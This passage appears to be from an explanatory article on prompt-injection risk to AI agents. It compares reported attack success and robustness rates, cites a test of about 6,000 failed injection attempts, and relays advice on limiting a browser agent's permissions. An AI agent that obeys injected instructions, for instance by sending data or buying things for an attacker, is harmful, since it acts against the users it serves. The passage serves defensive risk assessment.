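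Results also depend on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on. VentureBeat contrasts one laboratory's robustness score of 0.963, which came from known attacks on one type of product, with another's attack success rate of 31.5%. The latter was measured in 129 browser environments, before safeguards were applied, with an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. A robustness score of 0.963 is equivalent to a failure rate of 3.7%, but the gap between 3.7% and 31.5% reflects differences in the tests more than differences in the models.

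The probability that a company will suffer a breach depends on these percentages and also on how often somebody attacks, what the agent has permission to do, and whether anyone notices in time. A model with a failure rate of 5% that can only draft replies may be safer to use than one with a rate of 0.1% that can transfer money.

Willison (2026) discusses a test in which about 6,000 prompt injection attempts all failed. He agrees that the laboratories' training appears to make attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and typical, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. However, a more sophisticated attacker's attempts would not be typical, so the test does not guarantee that they would fail.

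OpenAI similarly advises users of its browser agent to keep it logged out of websites that a task doesn't require and to check what it is about to send or buy. It also suggests giving the agent a specific job instead of asking it to go through the inbox and do whatever seems necessary.
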